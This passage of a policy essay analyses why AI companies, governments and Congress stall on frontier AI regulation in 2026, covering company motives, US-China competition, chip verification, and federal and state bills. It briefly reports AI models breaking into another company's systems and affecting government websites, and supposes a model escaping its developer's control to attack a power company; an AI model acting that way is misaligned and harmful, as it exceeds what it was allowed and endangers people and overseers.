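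Karpf doubts that evaluators embedded in an AI company can stay independent without government backing. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers pay them well, they have something to lose by criticising it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

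Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he now calls for a law requiring embedded evaluators. Congress would still have to decide who chooses, pays and dismisses them. A public agency could do all three, though it would have to compete with the industry's salaries. Legislators could adopt this version of Amodei's idea without first judging his motives.

Reputation is another possible motive, and Amodei openly relies on it. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then often take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy also requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

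A company can improve its reputation through real safety work, but also through statements that commit it to little. It risks little by asking for a law that Congress seems unlikely to pass. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He founded xAI the same year. He may have meant what he signed and decided to compete when nobody paused, or he may have wanted time to catch up.

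### Actions that would tell the motives apart

A company's call for rules is more convincing when the rules would hurt that company. A fixed limit on capability hurts the leader much more than the companies behind it, because they can catch up while it waits. If every developer has to wait 90 days between models, the leader can keep most of its lead. Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning the race. If he is right, its support for a fixed limit would be more convincing than its support for an equal wait.

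Liability and state law provide another test. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey it should still face lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Both positions expose Anthropic to extra costs. OpenAI's earlier proposal for a federal framework called for preempting state law, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that it specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the safety rules would depend on. That assessment predates the July breach, and OpenAI may have changed its mind since. Amodei's essays are also not legislation, and Anthropic's own leaked draft disappointed safety advocates in October, so legislators should look at the legal text each company supports.

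Whether a company keeps a voluntary promise is more informative when a competitor is ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay should end in January, and Amodei has said the company would postpone training further if necessary. If another developer releases a much better model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits until its security is ready, the delay will look more like a sacrifice. Dropping its 14-day wait as soon as trouble arises would show that that promise meant little.

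Political donations are easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic's gift to a nonprofit related to Public First fits what the company publicly asks for. The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future fits the November statement less well, though the gift came first and Brockman may have changed his mind since. If he wants binding limits on superintelligence, he could ask Leading the Future to support them before he gives it more money.

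## Why governments hold back

A government could end the companies' race by penalising any developer that refuses to slow down, and several developers now say they want that. But governments have their own incentives to hold back, because a slowdown could reduce economic growth and military strength and let a rival gain ground, and voters might never thank them for it. Some officials also believe, with good reason, that rules written now would do more harm than good.

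### Growth and jobs

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in every market economy. Companies decide where to build, what to make and how many people to hire. A government can forbid them to do things, but it can't order them to invest. If they invest less, people lose their jobs, tax revenue falls and voters blame whoever is in office, so officials try to keep companies confident without being asked. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom described this as an automatic punishment, because companies that expect lower profits cut back even if they aren't trying to influence policy. Structural power is the usual name for the influence business has because governments depend on its investment, whether or not it lobbies.

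AI investment is large enough to matter politically. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the biggest cloud-computing companies will spend $527 billion worldwide on buildings and equipment in 2026. That equals more than 1.5% of annual US output, though some of the money goes to other countries. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs beyond the normal trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Those jobs are only about 0.2% of American employment, but a president whose policies ended them would face complaints.

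Share prices give politicians a faster warning. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. This resembles Lindblom's automatic punishment, since investors were reacting to policies the new Congress had not yet had a chance to propose. But we can't tell how much of the fall came from the election, because two of the three worries had nothing to do with regulation and the index was already about 7% below its October record before that day.

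The investors' political worry was also about data centres, and few of the proposed rules for frontier models would stop anyone from building data centres. A company that has to wait 90 days before its new model helps to build the next one still needs computers to serve its customers. Anthropic's shares even rose on the day it announced its own wait. Structural power should therefore protect data centres much better than it protects developers from outside testing. But so far, voters and governors have restricted data centres, where most of the money goes, while Congress has left frontier models alone. Governments seem to fear losing investment less when voters are angry about something they can see.

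Structural power also depends on whether companies can leave. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, warns in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that an AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or release its models for anyone to download. His warning applies less to the US than to most countries. An American developer that moved would still want American customers, and a law could cover every model sold in the US. The US government also controls exports of the advanced chips the developer would need.

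Smaller economies have more reason to fear that regulation will cost them investment or competitiveness. Chatham House notes that Britain's government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment. It also notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness.

### No votes for an accident that didn't happen

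In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared how American counties voted in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters there. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief after a disaster. It gained no detectable votes where the government had paid to prepare for one, although they estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A president who cared only about votes would therefore favor spending on relief over preparation.

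Sean Gailmard and John Patty pointed out in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters may reasonably refuse to reward prevention because they struggle to tell useful measures from wasteful ones.

Prevention is even harder to recognise when the disaster is rare. Suppose a law would cut the chance of a serious AI accident during one presidential term from 12% to 4%. Out of 100 such terms, 88 would have no accident even without the law, eight would avoid one because of it, and four would have one despite it. Voters can't distinguish the eight from the 88, so the law's successes look like needless caution, and its opponents can say it failed in the other four. Any delay the law causes to new products would occur in all 100 terms.

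Disaster-preparedness grants are obscure, though, while an AI law would be front-page news. Since large majorities want stricter rules, a president might win votes just by signing such a law, whether or not it made AI safer.

A disaster changes these incentives because politicians fear blame. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The article notes that presidents worked quickly with opposing majorities in Congress during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Chatham House thinks a lasting system of international AI governance may also emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing clearly hurts politicians more than cooperating does.

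If that is right, the crisis will probably have to be large. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation, but Congress passed no law. Waiting for something worse is risky, because the accident that finally persuades Congress may be one that people can't recover from.

### Governments as customers

National security agencies buy from the same companies that a frontier AI law would restrain. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Koonin lists intelligence collection, cyber operations, autonomous systems, strategic planning and logistics among the areas where better AI makes a country more powerful. Agencies that expect these advantages have a reason to resist anything that would delay better models.

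Governments may also resist limits on how they use AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Legislators often avoid this kind of fight by exempting the armed forces from AI laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

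Military and intelligence agencies may also favour some safety rules, because commanders want models that follow orders and intelligence agencies want to keep foreign thieves from copying the weights. But they already get much of what they want without a law. They can demand tests before they buy a model, and an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers share models with federal evaluators. According to Koonin, the order explicitly rules out any reading that would allow compulsory licensing. An agency that can already examine new models has less to gain from a law that makes access compulsory.

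### Why neither superpower wants to slow down first

The US and China face much the same problem as two racing companies, except that no government above them can impose a penalty. China could catch up if only the US slowed down, and would fall further behind if it slowed down alone. Even an equal slowdown might suit the US better than China, because it would preserve the American lead.

Koonin argues that governments keep international promises only as long as doing so requires little sacrifice. His example is climate change, where governments signed a series of agreements and then missed or revised their targets. He thinks an AI agreement would be harder to maintain because a country that broke it could gain military power as well as money. Democracies would also find it harder than authoritarian states to cheat in secret. He therefore calls regulation that slows only Western developers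 "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

This is a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a weaker one against outside testing or incident reports, which might slow developers very little. Its strength also depends on the size of the American lead. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models, but if chips give the US a long-term advantage, waiting a few months is less risky.

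Each government also has reason to suspect the other's talk of safety. Bessent says people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on China anyway. The Commerce Department did so on 16 November, when it further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Such controls appeal to Washington as a substitute for an agreement because they slow China without slowing American developers, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that an agreement would be about safety.

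China has AI rules, although American opponents of regulation sometimes talk as if it had none. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules that mostly control what citizens can read and see. All of these services must keep out content that the state forbids, and those that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Later rules require labels on AI-generated material. But the 2023 rules exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory can train a far more capable model without triggering them.

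However, the Communist Party doesn't always need a specific rule to stop a company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could probably shut down a domestic AI developer faster than Washington could, but it might not do so to prevent a catastrophe if that meant falling behind in AI.

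### How would either side check?

A government might accept limits if it could be sure that its rival was obeying them, but Koonin doubts that it could. Inspectors can find a nuclear weapons programme because it needs large factories and rare materials. Biological weapons are easier to hide, though suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI is harder still to monitor, because a data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He gives the example of somebody using rented computers to train a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

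That example is much smaller than the projects that worry most people. Training frontier AI models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips and buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings but can't show what the computers inside are doing.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden AI training. During training, each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to check that they got the same fingerprints. They would only need to examine a sample of the chips. If a country had a million chips and used 10,000 of them for a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the 10,000 about 95% of the time.

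Limits on AI chips only work if inspectors know where the chips are and can get to them. A secret data centre would defeat the limits, and they would have to tighten over time because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given ability requires. There are also political obstacles. Chatham House says that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. The US sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it wanted to. Technical work could reduce China's concern, for instance by letting inspectors check digital fingerprints inside a building that the developer controls, but it can't do much about the US objection.

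### Agreements that cost little

The US and China have so far agreed on measures that need little or no inspection. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the one-page Chinese statement gives few details. Bessent said in November the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

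The channel could still be valuable. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick, believable warning could prevent retaliation. Both sides benefit from such warnings even while they race, which is probably why they could agree on the channel. But it doesn't require anyone to build AI more slowly or carefully.

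When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is technically taking part. Koonin thinks a comprehensive treaty would be futile, but favours narrow agreements on autonomous weapons, biological weapons design and attacks on nuclear command systems, where the harm is great and few people would miss the benefits.

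Britain wants something broader. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree in 2027 when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
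- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before made the call more urgent. Burnham said AI had probably assisted the attack. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already reported the plan in September, before the attack.

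Britain has less to lose from a global agreement than the US, because most of the companies it would restrain are American. Burnham is concerned enough that the latest budget includes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services. But he is asking developers to be transparent and responsible, and the bill he promised alongside the compact covers cybersecurity, not the training of frontier models.

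### The case for waiting

Apart from votes and China, there is also a serious argument against early regulation, which is that delay would hurt people. AI already helps scientists find possible drugs and doctors read scans. If a future model led to a treatment that saved 50,000 lives a year, a safety rule that delayed it by 90 days would result in about 12,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. Nobody would ever know who those people were, just as nobody can identify the people a safety law saves.

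Delaying a model seldom delays a treatment by the same amount, because clinical trials take years and researchers can keep using the models they have. A short wait would do more harm in fields where AI's results are useful immediately, such as software, but fewer lives are at stake there.

Koonin also expects oncologists, farmers, teachers and eventually most citizens to want AI's benefits so much that no government could restrain development for long. He may be right about a halt lasting years. But most of these people would lose only a little from a short delay, and they would have trouble organising against it for the same reason the public has trouble organising for safety. And in polls, most daily AI users say they want more regulation.

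The harms are uncertain too. Suppose a rule costs society $20 billion in lost benefits, and the disaster it guards against would cost $5 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who expects it to lower the chance by two points should support it, and someone who expects a hundredth of a point should oppose it. Neither can prove the other wrong, because no such disaster has happened. Even people who agree that the danger is large may disagree about the rule, since a rule that relies on a bad test could leave the danger almost unchanged.

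Officials may not know what to regulate. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is expensive. Koonin thinks compulsory safety tests before release are unlikely to work, because AI has too many uses and risks and changes too quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which wants more safety work, also sees "significant limitations" in current methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

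Opponents of regulation conclude from these limitations that the government can't yet write a sensible test, while supporters conclude that developers can't show their next model is safe and so shouldn't build it yet. They disagree about who has to prove their case, and better tests would help both sides.

Some critics of new laws also distrust the industry. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They suspect that AI companies want a slowdown because the companies are spending money too fast. Their preference for existing law has the same weakness as Dickinson's, since such law mostly applies after the harm has happened.

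The case for waiting is strongest against detailed rules that would be hard to repeal, and much weaker against rules that help officials learn. Koonin himself would require American frontier laboratories to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and show the records to a government body. He also likes the idea of supervisors who, like bank examiners, could require fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. Both proposals go further than current federal law. He disagrees with moderate supporters of regulation mainly about the power to block a release and about whether any national rule can do much about AI worldwide.

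### The Trump administration in the autumn of 2026

Trump's public tone on AI changed several times between September and November. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

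News outlets disagree about what he said next. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives the word as "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign an American law. "Globalist" would suit an international summit and fit better with his earlier remark about guardrails, but that doesn't prove he said it. Either position makes things difficult for Burnham's compact.

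The administration's actions varied less than its language.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Incident channel and dialogue with China | No developer |
| 29 September | Safety accord with six companies | The companies, for as long as they choose |
| 16 November | Tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips | Chip sellers, data centre owners and their Chinese customers |
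| 19 November | Understanding with Xi on humans in military decisions | Both armed forces, with no published means of checking |

The only compulsory measure on the list holds back Chinese developers, as we would expect from a government that fears losing its lead more than it fears its own companies' models. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

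The administration isn't entirely united, however. Koonin notes that senior economic advisers have argued that developers should show frontier models are safe before releasing them. The June executive order was also a weaker version of a draft that Trump withdrew because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, has largely deferred to the White House, so a change in the administration's position could matter a great deal.

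AI executives have not made that change easier. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints about them from officials and legislators of both parties. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to persuade the public of AI's value. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe.

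Their irritation supports different policies. Moreno's letter implies that executives are exaggerating the danger, which would give Congress less reason to act, while Khanna thinks nobody can trust them, which would give it more. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wants his party to campaign against the industry's political money, but such a campaign could win votes without producing a law on frontier models.

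Anthropic gave its critics a better reason to be angry when Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September and didn't mention safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. Companies that ask for rules look less trustworthy when they report their own accidents late. But officials wouldn't have had to depend on Anthropic's judgement about when to report the incidents if a federal law had set a fixed deadline.

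## Why legislatures stall

In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives proposed a draft law that would have given frontier developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Congress has not passed that draft or any other bill that sets safety rules for frontier models, although members of both parties have written several. An AI bill can fail because one powerful person refuses to schedule a vote, or because supporters of federal rules disagree about what should happen to existing state rules.

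### Adding veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis described the general problem in *Veto Players* (2002). A new law passes only if every veto player agrees to it, and each agrees only if they prefer it to the current law. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of laws that can pass, but never enlarge it.

Suppose we rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10, the present law is at 1, and everyone prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal. A House majority whose ideal is 5 would accept anything up to 9, which is as far from 5 as 1 is. If a committee chair with an ideal of 4 must also agree, the limit falls to 7. A deciding senator with an ideal of 3 lowers it to 5, and a president with an ideal of 2 lowers it to 3. All four want stricter rules, but they can't pass anything stricter than 3. If the president is content with the present law, the others can't change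 it.

The most reluctant veto player limits how strict the rules can be, so replacing one of the others may change nothing. But bills cover more than one subject, and a reluctant president might accept stricter rules in exchange for a concession on another issue.

### From committee to signature

| Stage | Who can stop a bill | How its supporters can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, by never scheduling a vote | In the House, a petition signed by 218 members |
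| House floor | The Speaker, who controls the agenda | The same petition |
| Senate floor | The majority leader, who controls the schedule, or any 41 senators, who can keep debate going | 60 votes to end debate, or a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority |
| Agreement between the houses | Either house, by rejecting the other's text | Adding the bill to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill |
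| Signature | The president | Two-thirds of both houses |

In 2026 most AI bills stopped at the early stages. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past election day. That same week the House did pass a bill about charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. Voters were angrier about data centres than about any other part of AI.

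Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They come from different parties and could cite the summer's hacking incidents, but they still needed the Senate leadership to schedule the vote.

When Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, they will choose the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the committee chairs, so AI bills should reach the floor more easily. Getting those bills through the Senate and past the president, who remains in office, will be harder. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter published on 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). With 56 seats, it would still need at least four Republican votes to end debate and at least 11 to override a veto.

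### The trade over state laws

Preemption has divided the people who want federal rules, even though in theory it should help a bill pass. Companies would accept federal safety rules, and in return Congress would override the state laws they dislike.

Companies have a serious argument for a single national standard. A developer can't sensibly train one version of a frontier model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Fifty sets of audits could also cost a great deal without making a model any safer. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a White House plan for Congress that would stop states from regulating AI development, described in the plan as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but still let them enforce general laws on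 fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

Many supporters of regulation refuse to trade away states' power to regulate AI for a federal law because they expect Congress to stall again. If the federal law turned out to be too weak, the same veto players who delayed it could block amendments, and states could no longer fill the gap. Congress can't credibly promise to update the law, because one Congress can't bind the next.

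Suppose 40 senators want federal rules only if state laws survive, 35 want them only if they replace state laws, and 25 want no federal rules. Although 75 senators support federal rules, a bill that keeps state laws gets 40 votes and a bill that replaces them gets 35. A bill that replaced only some state laws would get the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster if it won over 27 senators from the first group and 33 from the second.

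### Preemption without federal rules

In 2025 Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws without offering federal safety rules in return. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws into a large tax and spending bill, which it passed in May by 215 votes to 214. Republican leaders chose that bill because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority under its budget procedure. But the procedure covers only taxes and spending, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive money from a $500 million fund.

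Seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they would lose. The vote does show that few senators wanted to go on record defending a ban that gave voters nothing in exchange.

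Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another bill to carry preemption. They tried the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left the language out.

President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order can't override state legislation. Only Congress or a court can do that, but a state that fears a lawsuit or needs the money may still soften its laws. The main state laws on frontier models were still standing in July 2026, when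 members of Congress wrote a clause to override them.

### The House bills of 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered much more in return for preemption. Their 269-page draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire licensed outside auditors twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

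The auditors would also judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard is difficult to apply because there is no agreed method for weighing benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a disaster that kills thousands.

In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. The override would begin as soon as the law passed, but developers would have up to a year to publish their plans. Since the duty to publish and follow a plan would also expire after three years, it might bind developers for only two years.

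Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make the federal standard a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. His group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also rejected preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labour groups opposed the draft too. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

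Charlie Bullock's reaction best illustrates the split. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed.

They did narrow it. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes. It has three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

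- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing power, must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and have an outside auditor check every year that they comply.
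- Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also let a licensed organisation assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

Unlike the June draft, the bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 90 days after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary can renew the order only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day. This goes beyond outside testing, but it is an emergency power and doesn't require developers to get approval for each model.

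The bill would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, but they would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This was enough for Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which now supports the bill, according to a release from Representative Trahan's office. Some other critics of the June draft may be open to a deal, since ARI lists narrow, conditional preemption among its terms for a federal law. However, Trahan's summary gives no expiry date for the new override, so states might lose authority over a smaller area but for longer.

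The FRONTIER Act conflicts with other bills. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026) describes a proposal by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous AI systems. But the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Members who support an emergency power would have to choose which department gets it, and each department has committees in Congress that want to protect its authority.

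In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A bill expires if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors then have to start again.

### The Senate draft and the Democrats' plans

Senators were meanwhile negotiating stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

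The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. No text was public by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could judge how far the override went. That detail had caused most of the trouble in the House.

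After the midterms, leading Democrats began making their own plans. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He would also set up a bipartisan joint committee on AI. Hickenlooper suggests a Senate select committee and says the party should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In the House, Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee in September.

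New committees could help members learn a technical subject without relying on companies. But a committee would become another veto player if it had to approve every AI bill, though not if it only investigated and advised.

The Democrats' victory may also make a deal over state laws harder to reach. Trump has repeatedly tried to weaken state AI laws, so he will probably want preemption in return for his signature. House Democrats quickly rejected preemption in June, and their party now has less reason to accept a bill it dislikes. A narrow override of state laws, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, seems the most likely compromise, but few senators have had to take a public position on it.

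### What states gave up to get a law

States have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has passed none, partly because fewer people can stop a state bill. Democrats hold large majorities in the California and New York legislatures, and the minority there can't block a bill by prolonging debate, as it can in the US Senate. That leaves the governor as the main obstacle. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that require roughly what companies already do became law.

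In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, to hire outside auditors, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people used them in dangerous settings, so smaller models could escape the rules even if they were just as harmful.

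He signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also publish a report before they release a frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns from retaliation, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down a model. An earlier version of SB 53 included outside audits, but the legislature removed them shortly before passing the bill.

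New York's governor also weakened the state's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul used this to replace much of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still publish safety plans, and they must report serious incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's usual one. The law also creates an office to oversee developers.

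California's and New York's laws are similar, which weakens the complaint that developers face a confusing patchwork of rules. A company that has written a safety plan for California has already done most of the work for New York. The complaint may become more convincing if other states pass conflicting laws, and a single federal rule would prevent such conflicts.

The June federal draft would have added the audits that California gave up, so in that respect it was stricter than anything either state had passed. Opponents of preemption still refused the trade because they didn't want to block laws that states might pass later.

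### Resistance after a law has passed

Opponents can also delay a law after it passes, as the European Union's experience shows. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes effect in stages. Bans on a few uses of AI began in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed that August. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due in August 2026.

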